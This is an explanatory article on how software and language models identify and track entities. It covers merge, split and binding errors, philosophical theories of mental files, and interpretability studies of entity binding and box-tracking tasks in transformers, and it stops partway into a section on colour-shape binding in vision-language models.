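# How AI systems track people and things, and how they mistake one for another

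## What it means to identify something, and the ways to get it wrong

Entity identification is the task of deciding which thing a name, picture or record refers to, and so whether two of them refer to the same thing. Software has to do this whenever it answers a question about a named person, combines two address books, follows a player through a football broadcast or picks the customer whose order it should cancel. Computer scientists study the task under several names. *Coreference resolution* groups the expressions in a text that refer to the same thing. *Entity linking* matches each expression to an entry in a reference list, such as an encyclopedia. *Record linkage* groups database rows that refer to the same thing.

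### Two Michael Jordans

Michael Jordan won six basketball championships with the Chicago Bulls. Another Michael Jordan, a leading researcher in machine learning, spent decades as a professor at the University of California, Berkeley. The basketball player is also known as Air Jordan.

Each man is an *entity*, a particular person, object, place or organisation that a system has to distinguish from others. A *mention* is one occurrence of a name, description, image or record that stands for an entity. A newspaper page that prints "Jordan" five times contains five mentions, which may refer to one man or both. The two men are *homonyms*, different entities that share a name. "Air Jordan" is an *alias*, one of several names for the same entity. Different entities can also share an alias, since Nike sells a shoe called Air Jordan.

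A program makes a *merge error* when it treats two different entities as one, for example by writing a single biography that combines Michael Jordan, the Berkeley professor, with Michael Jordan, the Bulls player who won six championships. It makes a *split error* when it treats one entity as two or more, for example by listing Air Jordan and Michael Jordan of the Bulls as two athletes. *Binding* means linking an attribute, place or role to the entity it belongs to. A program that keeps the two men separate can still make a *binding error*, such as giving the player the professor's birth year, 1956 instead of 1963. In a single sentence of output, a binding error can look just like a merge error. Other facts in the output help distinguish them, because after a merge the player is likely to be given the professor's employer and publications as well.

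*Mahānāma* (Sarkar, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) marks about 109,000 mentions of 5,500 entities in the Sanskrit epic the Mahābhārata. The archer hero Arjuna appears under 126 names, three characters are called Arjuna, and ten are called Janamejaya. Some aliases, such as Savyasācī ("ambidextrous") for Arjuna, look nothing like the usual name, so comparing spellings can't link them. Knowing Sanskrit is not enough either. On a sample of 1,000 verses, an expert who had worked on the epic scored 0.80 for agreement with the dataset about who was meant (1 would be full agreement), a second Sanskrit expert scored 0.68, and students with school-level Sanskrit scored 0.56.

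### Counting the errors

Suppose a database holds five records. A1, A2 and A3 belong to one person, and B1 and B2 belong to another. A system sorts them into {A1, A2, B1}, {A3} and {B2}. How well did it do?

One way to score the result is to take the records two at a time and treat every pair the system grouped together as a prediction of "same". The system predicts three pairs. A1–A2 is correct, but A1–B1 and A2–B1 are false merges, so its *pairwise precision*, the share of predicted pairs that are correct, is 1/3. There are four true pairs. The system found A1–A2 but missed A1–A3, A2–A3 and B1–B2, which are false splits, so its *pairwise recall*, the share of true pairs it found, is 1/4. Researchers often combine precision P and recall R into one number, F1 = 2PR/(P + R), which is 2/7 here, or about 0.29.

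A system can be right about nearly all pairs of records without finding any matches. For example, 1,000 records, two for each of 500 people, form 499,500 pairs, of which 500 match. A program that never joins any records is right about 99.9% of the pairs but has a recall of zero.

Many systems give each pair of records a similarity score and classify the two as the same if the score is above a *decision threshold*. Suppose the scores are 0.95 for A1–A2, 0.80 for A2–B1, 0.70 for B1–B2, 0.60 for A2–A3, and below 0.50 for the rest. If the system joins A1 to A2 and A2 to B1, it also groups A1 with B1, however different those two records are.

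| Threshold | Groups | False merges | False splits | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | {A1, A2} {A3} {B1} {B2} | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 0.75 | {A1, A2, B1} {A3} {B2} | 2 | 3 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| 0.65 | {A1, A2, B1, B2} {A3} | 4 | 2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 0.55 | {A1, A2, A3, B1, B2} | 6 | 0 | 2/5 | 1 |

Loosening the threshold never reduces false merges or increases false splits. Precision can rise or fall, and it rises in the last row because half of the newly joined pairs are correct. The wrong pair A2–B1 scores higher than three of the four correct pairs, so no threshold gives the correct grouping here and the system needs better evidence.

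A label for the type of thing is one such piece of evidence. *AutoOntic* (Chepurova, Bulatov and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that turns text into a network of facts and compares names only together with their types, so that Paris the city and Paris the person stay distinct. The program then groups names whose similarity passes a threshold and uses a language model to decide whether to merge or split each group. A label as coarse as "person" would not distinguish the two Jordans or the three Arjunas.

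Scores of this kind also depend on whether a program is given the mentions or has to find them. On the Mahābhārata, the best program for grouping mentions reached an F1 of about 52%. An entity-linking program, given a list of the characters and their descriptions to choose from, reached 93% when Sarkar and colleagues marked the mentions for it, and 64% when it had to find them itself. Much of its error in the second test therefore came from finding the mentions, not from deciding which character each one referred to.

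### Why a wrong merge is harder to repair

If a shop has two records for one customer, a clerk who notices this can merge them. Both records describe the same person, so merging them loses nothing, though the clerk may have to choose between an old address and a new one.

A merged record, by contrast, might hold two telephone numbers, one address and a list of purchases, with nothing to show which customer each belongs to. The clerk can divide it only if the shop kept *provenance*, a record of which source each stored fact came from. If the merge also overwrote one customer's address with the other's, the clerk needs the original records too. Builders of large databases therefore have a reason to keep their sources after a merge. AutoOntic saves the result of every stage, so that a person can inspect what the program had before it joined anything.

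Splits can still cause harm. A hospital with two files for one patient may prescribe penicillin because the allergy is noted in the other file. Merges are often easier to notice than splits, because a merged record tends eventually to show conflicting details, such as two birth years or two employers, while facts in separate records don't clash. Merges are also often harder to undo.

To correct its own mistakes, a system needs three different abilities: it must notice an error, find the cause and undo the consequences. Suppose a biography of Michael Jordan gives both 1956 and 1963 as his birth year. Noticing the error only takes a comparison of the two numbers. To find the cause, which could be a merge, a binding error or a misprint, the system has to check the source of each year. If the page that gives 1956 also describes a career at Berkeley, a merge is the likely explanation. Undoing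 the consequences then means splitting the record and correcting anything derived from it, such as a summary, a recommendation or an invitation sent to the wrong man. A system can manage the first step and fail at the other two, so a chatbot's admission of error is not evidence that anything behind its answer has changed.

### Mental files, and whom a merged one is about

The philosophical theory of *mental files* fits these cases closely. On this theory, which François Recanati has worked out in most detail, a person who thinks about a particular thing keeps a file on it and adds information as it comes in. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, stress that a file can be about someone called Lucie even if everything in it is false of her. It is about her because the person keeping it has an outside connection to her, such as having seen her or heard reports of her.

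Files matter for reasoning because a thinker can go from "a is F" and "b is G" in the same file straight to "something is both F and G", without a further premise that a is b. Recanati (2015), in *Cognitive Dynamics*, calls this trading upon identity. It is also how a merge error spreads. "Jordan won six championships" and "Jordan taught at Berkeley" are both true, but of different people. If both are in a single Jordan file, the thinker can conclude, by a normally sound step, that some Berkeley professor won six championships. A split error instead blocks conclusions that the thinker ought to reach.

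The theory also allows mistakes to be corrected. Someone who comes to believe that two things are one can link the two files or merge them, and Leonardi (2013), reviewing Recanati's book *Mental Files*, notes that a merge often preserves records of the earlier stage. Files can also split. In Recanati's example, a man watches an object, the object disintegrates, and a drug makes him go on seeming to see it. Later he wonders whether the thing he sees is the thing he saw at the start. He needs two files to wonder this, so his original file splits. A memory file takes over the early information and refers to the original object, while the file for what he seems to see now refers to nothing. The early information can be separated because it goes to the file that derives from the early contact, just as provenance records allow information in a database to be separated by source.

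Before anyone divides a merged file, it may be about the *dominant source* of its information, an idea Cappelen and Dever take from the philosopher Gareth Evans. In Evans's story, a youth nicknamed Turnip leaves his village, and many years later the old villagers mistake a stranger who settles there for him. At first "Turnip" still refers to the youth, but the name gradually shifts to the newcomer as the villagers learn more about him. Cappelen and Dever apply this idea to an imaginary credit-scoring network. Its output is about Lucie if she is the dominant source of the data the bank fed in, even if some of another person's data is mixed in. It could come to be about that other person if enough of their data arrived. They add that what counts as dominant depends partly on what the users care about. This account is plausible for a file with a few stray facts in it, but it doesn't help much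 when two people have contributed equally.

Recanati's answer, as Leonardi describes it, is stricter, because a file with the right connection to two people refers to neither. The American philosopher Ruth Millikan holds that the content of such a file has become ambiguous. In *Unicepts*, Millikan (2025) calls it "equivocal" and compares it to the idea of weight before physicists distinguished weight from mass. She uses the milder term "redundant" for one thing stored in several places. In *On Unclear and Indistinct Ideas*, Millikan (2021) argues that misidentifying something does more than create a false belief, because it "muddies the very content of the thought involved".

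Camp (2002) argues that confused claims are neither true nor false, although reasoning with them can still be valid. His example is Fred, who owns an ant colony with two big ants, believes there is only one, and calls it Charley. To judge Fred's reasoning, Camp imagines two authorities who each take "Charley" to be a different ant, and he records whether they answer yes, no, both or neither. MacFarlane, in *The Logic of Confusion*, finds a flaw in this scheme, which the Jordans illustrate. One authority accepts "he won six championships" and rejects "he taught at Berkeley", while the other does the reverse. Both would reject the claim that he did both, yet Camp's rules give it the value "yes and no". MacFarlane tentatively proposes to call each sentence true or false relative to one of the two individuals, which makes the combined claim false for each. That seems more useful for anyone checking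 a garbled biography. MacFarlane also distinguishes Fred's confusion from carelessness. Fred has one folder with two sources (a merge error, in the vocabulary above), whereas a careless thinker has two folders and puts papers in the wrong one (a binding error).

Philosophers disagree about whether a split is as bad, in theory, as a merge. Unnsteinsson, in *Confusion and Reference*, holds that both disrupt a speaker's ability to refer in the normal way. Someone who thinks Superman and Clark Kent are two people intends to talk about Superman and not about Clark, and no one fits that intention. Radulescu (2025), in *Separatory Confusion Does Not Corrupt*, argues that only merges do this damage. In his example of a merge, a child loves a teddy bear called Bill, unaware that her father alternates two identical bears, and when she talks about "Bill" years later, she refers to neither. In his example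 of a split, Peter thinks that Paderewski the pianist and Paderewski the politician are different men, but both of his ideas still refer to the one Paderewski. Radulescu objects that Unnsteinsson's argument would also imply that people who believe the Earth is flat, and so don't intend to talk about a sphere, fail to refer to the Earth, when in fact they do refer to it. The objection seems right at least for duplicate customer records, since each of the two still leads to the correct customer.

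A merge can also go unnoticed for a long time. Radulescu describes an art critic who believes that the painter Francis Bacon was also the philosopher of that name, yet discusses the paintings without difficulty. In the same way, a system with a merged Jordan file can answer every question about basketball correctly, so a test limited to basketball will not find the error.

### Looking for identity inside a neural network

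A language model is a *neural network*, a large collection of simple arithmetic units in successive *layers*, with adjustable weights on the connections between them. Training changes the weights in small steps to reduce an error score. Nobody builds a set of files into the network, so if it distinguishes two Jordans, researchers have to search its numbers to find out how.

The model first splits its text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Every layer then computes a new list for every token. The list for a piece of input at a given layer is called a *hidden state*. The token "Jordan" starts with the same list whichever Jordan is meant. *Attention* changes this by adding information from other tokens to a token's list. For the token at position i, the network computes a weight a_ij for each position j up to and including i, with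 the weights adding up to 1. It then adds the weighted sum Σ a_ij v_j to the token's list, where v_j is a vector computed from the hidden state at position j. The hidden state at "Jordan" in "the Berkeley professor Michael Jordan" can therefore include information from "Berkeley". Networks of this design are called *transformers*.

Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, measured how well language models' hidden states separate one entity from another. They took the hidden states that five models, released between 2019 and 2024, produced for mentions of entities. They then checked whether mentions of the same entity lay close together and apart from the rest, using scores analogous to precision and recall. Because these models process each word using only the text before it, the researchers entered each sentence twice and read the state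 at the second occurrence, when the whole context was available. In Llama-2 7B, a model from Meta, the summary score for ambiguous names rose from 0.38 before the first layer to 0.87 at the eighth. Mentions of Georgia the country and Georgia the American state, for example, start out mixed together and end up clearly separated. The best scores for aliases were lower, at 0.66 to 0.8 across the models compared with 0.8 to 0.9 for ambiguous names, though the researchers caution that the two sets of scores are not directly comparable. For entities whose names look very different, such as the basketball team Saski Baskonia, also known as Taugrés, Llama-2 7B scored only 0.5.

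The same researchers also used a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to read a piece of information out of hidden states. It named the right entity with an F1 of around 0.9, and did best about a fifth of the way through the layers. For both measurements, the researchers first compressed each hidden state to 20 numbers with a method that uses the correct labels to find the directions that best separate the entities. The results therefore show that someone who already knows what to look for can find the information in the states, but not that the model uses it to produce an answer.

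*Activation patching* tests whether a model uses the information in a hidden state by replacing that state with one from another input and checking whether the output changes. A researcher runs the model on a sentence about the basketball player and saves the hidden state at "Jordan" in some layer. The researcher then runs the model on a sentence about the professor, replaces the state at the same place with the saved one, and lets the later layers run. If the model now continues with the Bulls instead of Berkeley, that state helped determine which man the answer was about. If nothing changes, the model may be drawing on another position or layer, or on several at once. A change can also be misleading, because the saved state contains other information about the first sentence, such as its topic. The cleanest experiments therefore use two inputs that differ only in who is meant.

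## Objects in boxes: how language models keep track of what is where

A reader who knows which Jordan a story is about still has to keep track of what happens to him, such as which team he plays for now and which city he has left. Researchers call this *entity tracking*. The best-known test of it for language models uses everyday objects in numbered boxes instead of people.

### The boxes task

Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, designed the test. Each text lists the contents of seven boxes, continues with up to twelve operations that put an object into a box, remove one or move one to another box, and stops in the middle of a sentence about one of the boxes. For example:

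> The spoon is in Box 0, the candle is in Box 1, the ticket and the glove are in Box 2, the radio is in Box 3, the map is in Box 4, the shell is in Box 5, the brush is in Box 6. Put the ring into Box 1. Remove the glove from Box 2. Move the spoon from Box 0 to Box 1. Box 1 contains the

A correct answer names the candle, the ring and the spoon, in any order. Naming only two of the three, or adding the glove, counts as wrong.

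Kim and Schuster chose objects whose locations a model can't guess from patterns in its training text. That text gives a model good reason to expect eggs in a bowl, but none to expect a brain in Box 4 rather than Box 5. Kim and Schuster also wanted to avoid a weakness in an earlier experiment by Li, Nye and Andreas, who used a probe to predict the contents of beakers from a model's hidden states. The probe was right about three quarters of the time, but in most cases the beaker had not changed since the start, or an instruction such as "drain the fourth beaker" was enough to determine its contents. Only 12.4% of cases required combining the starting contents with what happened afterwards, and the probe was right on 3.1% of those.

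The first results on boxes were also poor. OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's Flan-T5 mostly repeated the starting contents, so they did far better on boxes that had not changed than on boxes that had. GPT-3.5 did better than a baseline that guesses among the objects mentioned together with the box, and after seven operations on the same box it still gave the exact contents more than a quarter of the time. The GPT-3.5 versions, unlike the GPT-3 versions, had trained on large amounts of program code. Kim and Schuster suspected that this made the difference, because code is full of variables whose values change. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal, 2024) tested open models from the DeepSeek, Gemma and Llama 2 families and concluded that training on code does help.

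Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, a later open model with 70 billion *parameters*, or weights, does much better. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that, with two worked examples in its input, the model gave the exact contents of a box 91% of the time after one operation on that box and 57% of the time after seven. When given only the text to complete, it scored 29% after one operation, so a low score on this task can come from the format of the question as well as from a failure to track the contents.

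### Markers that link an object to its box

The simplest case has no operations. The text says which thing goes with which, and the model only has to keep the pairs straight, as it would with the colours and shapes in a picture. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, used texts that place Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and then ask for Bob's city. They proposed that the model adds a marker to the hidden state of each name and each country, and that the two members of a pair get matching markers. For the pair with number k, made up of person e and country a:

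state(e) = f_E(e) + b_E(k) and state(a) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)

Here f is the part that depends on the word, and b is the marker, which depends only on k. To answer a question about Bob, the model retrieves the country whose marker has the same number as Bob's.

If this is right, swapping the markers should swap the answers. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the two countries' markers by averaging over many texts. In LLaMA-30B, an early Meta model, they added that difference to one country's hidden state and subtracted it from the other's. Accuracy fell from at least 99% to at most 3%, as expected if the swap caused a binding error that paired Alice with Thailand and Bob with France. Swapping the people's markers had the same effect. Swapping both sets at once, which should restore the original pairs, brought accuracy back to at least 97%. Using random vectors instead barely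 lowered accuracy.

The marker stays with a word's hidden state and doesn't simply record the word's place in the text. When Feng and Steinhardt altered the signals that encode each word's position, so that the two names traded places, the answers hardly changed.

The network turns a matching marker into an answer through attention. Each layer contains several *attention heads*, units that work in parallel, each with its own weights. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, searched Llama-7B for the heads that matter, using seven boxes with letters as labels and no operations. They ended up with 72. When they replaced the output of every other head with its average, the model still gave the right object 66% of the time, exactly as often as the intact model (guessing gives 14%). The 72 heads form four groups. If the text includes "the spoon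 is in Box F" and ends "Box F contains the", they work in this order:

1. At the earlier "F", *structure reader* heads collect information from the phrase about the spoon.
2. At the "F" in the question, *position detector* heads attend to the earlier "F" and pick up the object's position in the list.
3. At the final "the", *position transmitter* heads copy that position from the "F" in the question.
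4. Also at the final "the", but in later layers, *value fetcher* heads use the position to attend to "spoon" and raise its score as the next word.

The name "structure readers" is partly a guess based on the words these heads attend to, because patching did not show what they pass on. The evidence on the position heads is stronger. The researchers ran the model on a text that asked about the third box, then copied the output of these heads into a run on a second text, which asked about the first box. The model then tended to name the third object in the second text, so the heads had passed on a place in the list rather than the name of an object. Further training on arithmetic raised the model's accuracy on boxes from 66% to 82%, and the same 72 heads could reproduce almost nine tenths of the improved performance.

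Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, describe a general pattern behind such steps, which they call a *lookback*. The network makes two copies of a marker. One copy, the *address*, sits next to information that may be useful later, the *payload*. The other copy, the *pointer*, sits at a later word where the model needs that information. Attention compares the pointer with the addresses at earlier words, finds the one that matches and copies its payload to the later word. This suits a network that reads from left to right, because it processes the story before it reaches the question.

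Their test used stories in which two people in a restaurant each fill a container with a drink. In one story the drinks were beer and then coffee, and the right answer was coffee. In another the right answer was tea, the first drink mentioned. The researchers took the hidden state at the last word of the tea story and put it into the coffee story, one layer at a time. From layer 56 of Llama-3-70B onwards, the answer became "tea", which shows only that the model had already computed its answer by then. Between layers 34 and 52 the answer became "beer", which was wrong for both stories but was the first drink in the coffee story. The state at those layers must therefore hold something like "the first drink", which the model then looks up in the text it is given.

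### Long lists

In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) used longer lists than two drinks or seven boxes. They tested nine models, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on lists of up to 20 pairs or triples. They ran two of the models on ten kinds of text and the other seven on two kinds. Their main experiment separates three things that a model might use to find an answer.

In one text, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In a second text, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. The researchers copy the model's hidden state at the end of the second question into its run on the first. If the state holds a position, the model should output "jam", because Ann comes second in the second text and jam comes second in the first. If it holds the word "Ann", the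 model should output "ale", which Ann loves in the first text. If it holds a pointer to the answer itself, the model should output "pie". The researchers call these the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms.

The models used all three mechanisms, positional, lexical and reflexive, in proportions that depended on the group's place in the list. In a list of 20 groups, position almost entirely determined the answer at the beginning and end. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of the answers, and many of the others came from neighbouring groups. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms had much of the influence there.

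The reflexive mechanism, which uses a pointer to the answer, exists because attention only reaches backwards. In "Tim loves tea", the model processes "Tim" before "tea", so the hidden state at "Tim" contains nothing about tea that a later question, "Who loves tea?", could match. The model has to use "tea" to find a pointer back to "Tim". The example with the spoon and the candle has the same order, with each object before its box number. To show that the copied state held a pointer and not the answer, the researchers repeated the experiment with an answer, "cod", that did not occur in the new text. The model did not output "cod" when they copied the same state as before, but it did when they copied the state from one layer later.

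From these results they built a formula for the score of the item at place i:

score(i) = w_pos · N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex · 1(i = i_L) + w_ref · 1(i = i_R)

N is a bell curve centred on i_P, the place that the positional mechanism indicates, and its width σ grows towards the middle of the list. The other two terms each add a fixed amount at one place, i_L for the lexical mechanism and i_R for the reflexive mechanism. The formula's predictions scored 0.95 for similarity to the actual probabilities of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, where 1 means identical. A formula that used only position, as a single sharp peak, scored 0.44, slightly worse than treating all places as equally likely.

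The bell curve suggests that binding errors can arise in long texts when position is blurred and the other signals are weak, so that the model answers with a property from a neighbouring group. When the researchers inserted 10,000 tokens of filler between the groups, the lexical mechanism weakened and position became nearly useless in the first half of the text, except for the very first group. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest this may be one reason language models often overlook facts in the middle of a long input.

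### Gathering the facts only when asked

In all these experiments, the pairs never change. When objects do move, a model could either update a record of what is in every box after each sentence or collect the relevant information only when it reaches the question.

Tang and colleagues probed CodeLlama-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model with extra training on code, for a running account of where each object was. The probes used the hidden state at the last word before the answer. One set predicted each object's location, which could be any of the seven boxes or none. For objects mentioned in the text, these probes were right less than 30% of the time, compared with about 12% for guessing. Another set predicted only whether each object was in the box named in the question, and was right nearly 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Llama-3.1-70B showed the same pattern.

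The 90% figure overstates how well the probes work, because most objects are not in the box and "no" is usually right. Their recall was 63% and their precision 57%. One or two words earlier, at the box number in the question, the same kind of probe had a recall of only 36% and a precision of 9%. The network therefore seems to combine the information about the box's contents only at the very end. Simple probes like these could miss a record of all the boxes if the network stores it in a more complicated form, so the 30% figure doesn't prove that no such record exists.

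A model that works out a box's contents only after the question seems to handle all the operations at once, rather than in order, one layer after another. If it worked in order, its earlier layers would contain the earlier states of the box, first the candle alone and then the candle and the ring. Tang and colleagues trained probes for these past states and found that they were readable at about the same layers as the final one. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) also reports that models retrieve an object directly from the place where the text first mentions it, while information about the boxes passes through several words in between. A circuit of 3 to 10% of the model's components was enough for nearly the full performance.

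A model can do well on the standard boxes task without following the sequence of events, because the last operation that names an object determines where it is. To list the contents of Box 1, the model can collect the objects linked to that box and leave out those that have been removed. Kim and Schuster also tried an instruction that defeats this shortcut, "move the contents of Box 2 to Box 5", which doesn't name the contents. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell quickly towards chance as the number of these operations grew. T5, a Google model that was almost perfect on the standard task after training on it, made nearly all its remaining mistakes on operations that depend on the current contents of a box.

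These models keep notes with matching markers and combine them when asked a question. They do not seem to keep anything like Recanati's mental files for the boxes, at least not files that they update as they read. One advantage of this approach over the merged customer record is that a wrong answer overwrites nothing. Every sentence is still in the input, so a differently worded question may get the right answer.

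### A removal tag without an address

Tang and colleagues then examined the operations one by one. The model handles putting an object into a box much as it handles the original description. It marks the new object as present, and a similar chain of heads finds it later, although the heads that link an object to its box are mostly different.

Removal is harder to study because its effect is that the model does not output something. The researchers compared the removed object's score as a possible next word with its score in the same text without the removal. The removed object dropped in the ranking of objects. It also dropped, though less, when the removal involved a box the question did not ask about.

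The researchers suspected that part of a hidden state acts as a tag meaning "removed", and they trained probes to find it. In "Remove the glove from Box 2", the probes could read the tag at both the object, "glove", and the box number. The researchers then erased the tag at each place separately by deleting the directions the probe uses from the hidden state. Erasing it at "glove" in an early layer made the model list the glove again, while erasing it at the box number didn't change whether the model listed the glove. So the network contains information about which box the glove was removed from, but the model uses the tag on the object, which suppresses "glove" whichever box the question is about.

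In the standard boxes task this does no harm. No two objects share a name, so a glove that has left Box 2 is nowhere else either. Tang and colleagues therefore wrote three new tests in which a tag without a box should lead to a wrong answer, with 300 texts each:

| Test | Failures, 13B | Failures, 70B | Repaired, 13B | Repaired, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing an absent object: the hat is in Box 3, the text removes "the hat from Box 0", and the question is about Box 3 | 84% | 49% | 66% | 59% |
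| Two objects with one label: there is a pill in Box 0 and another in Box 3, the text removes the one in Box 0, and the question is about Box 3 | 56% | 27% | 73% | 74% |
| Putting an object back: the text removes the peach from Box 1, then puts it into Box 0, and the question is about Box 0 | 62% | 1% | 24% | 50% |

A failure is a case in which the model leaves out the object in question. "Repaired" is the share of failures in which the model included the object after the researchers cancelled the tag.

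The test with two pills produces a simple merge error. Both pills have the same name, and when one is removed, the model treats both as removed. A shop would make the same mistake if it cancelled every order under the name Jordan because one Jordan had cancelled. The model need not have confused the pills from the start, since the two mentions may well have different markers. It merges them when one is removed, because the tag applies to the word they share.

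The high failure rates for the absent hat are harder to interpret. A person who reads "remove the hat from Box 0", when the only hat is in Box 3, might assume the writer named the wrong box and take the hat out of Box 3. Some of the 84% and 49% could come from the models interpreting the instruction this way. The text about the pills can't be read as that kind of mistake, so the larger model's 27% on it is more informative.

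The 70B model almost never failed when the text put an object back, so some other signal, perhaps about the order of events, must override the tag in those cases. In the 13B model, cancelling the tag repaired only 24% of these failures. Tang and colleagues think that repairing the rest requires getting the operations in the right order, which changing the tag cannot do. Cancelling the tag repaired 50% of the 70B model's failures, but that figure comes from only a handful of texts.

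Cancelling the tag gives good evidence that the tag causes the errors, but it isn't yet a remedy. The researchers knew which removal had gone wrong, and they report the layer at which the intervention worked best. When applied to a correct removal, the same intervention brings back an object that really has gone, which is how they first located the tag. To correct itself, a model would have to detect which removals had hit the wrong object, and the experiment doesn't show that either model can. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so their failure rates may not reflect those of the best systems in late 2026.

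### People and small models reading stories

Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, reach a much more favourable conclusion. They gave short stories to 48 people and to models of many sizes. In a typical story, a woman tidying her room puts a key into a basket and notices a photo there. She then moves the key to a box and the photo to a bag, and glances out of the window. The task is to keep track of where the key is.

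The people were right 75% of the time when they typed the place and 79% when they chose between two options. For typed answers, accuracy fell from 87% with one object in one place to 65% with three objects in three places. The number of objects and moves affected accuracy, but how recently the story had mentioned the object made no significant difference.

Each model's choice was the continuation it gave the higher probability, out of one in which the woman later takes the key from the right place and one in which she takes it from a wrong place. The accuracy of the Pythia models, an open family, rose from 54% at 70 million parameters to 90% at 12 billion, reaching the human level at 410 million. Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, with about 70 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at every level of difficulty. Accuracy was similar whether the objects were keys and photos, invented words such as "kel",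 or things that can't be put in a container, such as "happiness", so the models were not just guessing which objects usually go into which containers.

Models with fewer than a billion parameters matched people only when choosing between continuations. When models had to name the place themselves, Pythia and the others that weren't trained to follow instructions did no better than chance. The smallest instruction-trained model in the study, a 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, scored 55%, and the 32-billion version scored 94%.

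These results don't contradict the results on boxes, because the stories are an easier test. Each question is about where an object is, and the object's last move gives the answer. A box can hold several objects, so answering a question about its contents requires collecting all of them and leaving out those that have been removed. In the stories, every object that leaves one place goes to another, and no two objects share a name. Even if the models attach a removal tag to the key when it leaves the basket, the tag would not cause an error, because it suppresses the word "key" and the answer is the word "box". A model with the flaw that Tang and colleagues found could therefore get a perfect score on these stories.

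The human scores also depend on the conditions. People had at most 40 seconds to read a story and 15 seconds to answer, while a transformer can attend to every word of the text as it answers. Even before this study, Kim and Schuster thought that a fair comparison would let people reread the text. They doubted that many people could keep seven boxes in memory, but they had no trouble with the task themselves when they could reread. Drożdż and Heilbron set the time limits to measure how people follow a story rather than how they solve a puzzle. Their comparison supports the claim that large models follow simple movements more reliably than people who read the story once, quickly. Nobody in the study had to track two pills, but it seems unlikely that many people would lose track of the second one with the text in front of them.

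The stories also weaken the case that models need code to learn tracking. According to Drożdż and Heilbron, the earlier work on boxes found reliable tracking only in models with at least 7 billion parameters that had been trained on very large amounts of code. The 410-million-parameter Pythia model is far smaller and learned mostly from ordinary text. But its training data also included some code, so the researchers leave open whether a model could learn tracking from prose alone.

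### Writing the steps down

A transformer can carry out only as many steps in a row as it has layers before it produces a word. If it writes down intermediate results, every word it writes becomes part of its input, and it makes a new pass through all its layers to produce the next word. In the spoon example, a model could write "Box 1: candle, ring" after the first operation and "Box 1: candle, ring, spoon" after the third. It would then only have to copy the last line.

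Writing out the steps is known to help with tracking, and Tang and colleagues suggest why. The signal at the box number, which indicates which box an object has left, became harder to read with each further operation, while the signal at the object stayed steady. Written steps divide the text into short stretches, over which the more precise box-number signal may survive, though they did not test this explanation. A written list would also distinguish the two pills by placing them under different boxes, provided that the model updates the right line when one is removed.

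Written steps also make mistakes easier to find. If the pill disappears from the line for Box 3, a reader can see the operation where it went missing, whereas a reader can't see a tag inside the network. But a wrong line also affects every line after it, which matters more when a software agent keeps its notes for weeks.

Reasoning in writing also doesn't guarantee that a model will succeed on problems longer than those it was trained on. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) compares written reasoning with a method that trains a model to carry an internal state forward as it reads. The tasks were to track a value that flips back and forth, like a light switch, and to track several variables that hold whole numbers. The models were trained on short sequences and then tested on sequences of up to 100 steps. Those with the internal state handled the extra length better than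 those that reasoned in writing.

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026), published in November, provides the newest evidence on leading models. It sorts tracking problems by difficulty. In the easiest problems, a value never changes once the text has set it. In harder problems, a new value can replace the old one, and in still harder ones, the new value depends on the old one, as with the light switch. The hardest group has no such restrictions. None of the pretrained models tested, including closed frontier models, could reliably solve problems in which the new value depends on the old one.

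The standard boxes task seems to belong with the problems in which a new value replaces the old, because the last operation that names an object determines where it is. That would make the task easier than the problems on which the frontier models failed, so their failure there doesn't mean they would fail at this one. This would no longer hold if the task included an instruction to swap whatever is in Box 2 with whatever is in Box 5, because the new contents of each box would depend on the old ones, and a model couldn't find an object by looking for the last sentence that mentions it.

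## Coloured shapes: attaching a feature to the wrong object

In the boxes task, a model can read which object is in which box. With a picture, it has to work out which colour goes with which shape from where they appear. A model makes a binding error when, for example, it describes a red square and a blue circle as a blue square and a red circle. It has the right number of objects, both colours and both shapes, but it has attached each colour to the wrong shape.

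People make the same mistake when they have too little time to look. If an experimenter briefly flashes some blue As and red Bs, viewers quite often report a blue B or a red A. According to *Illusory conjunctions and the cerebral hemispheres*, they do this more often than they report a feature that wasn't there, as in a green A. The psychologists Anne Treisman and Hilary Schmidt first described these *illusory conjunctions* in 1982. The errors fit a theory that Treisman and Gelade had proposed in *A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention* (1980), which says that people must direct attention to objects one after another to join their features correctly. *Demystifying visual awareness* disputes this explanation. In one of the original experiments, viewers had to identify digits as well as coloured letters, and the paper argues that the combined task was too complex to do all at once, so people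 made the most obvious kinds of error.

### Why shared features interfere

A *vision-language model* is a network that takes both pictures and text. It cuts a picture into small square patches and turns each patch into a token, which the later layers process much like a word.

Such a network could use a separate code for every combination of features, one for red squares, another for red circles and so on. With eight colours and eight shapes it would need 64 codes. Or it could reuse one code for each colour and one for each shape, which takes only 16. Reusable codes also help with new cases, because whatever the network learns about red triangles carries over to other red things. The trouble starts when there are two objects. If the network just added up the codes, two different pictures would give the same total:

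red + square + blue + circle = blue + square + red + circle

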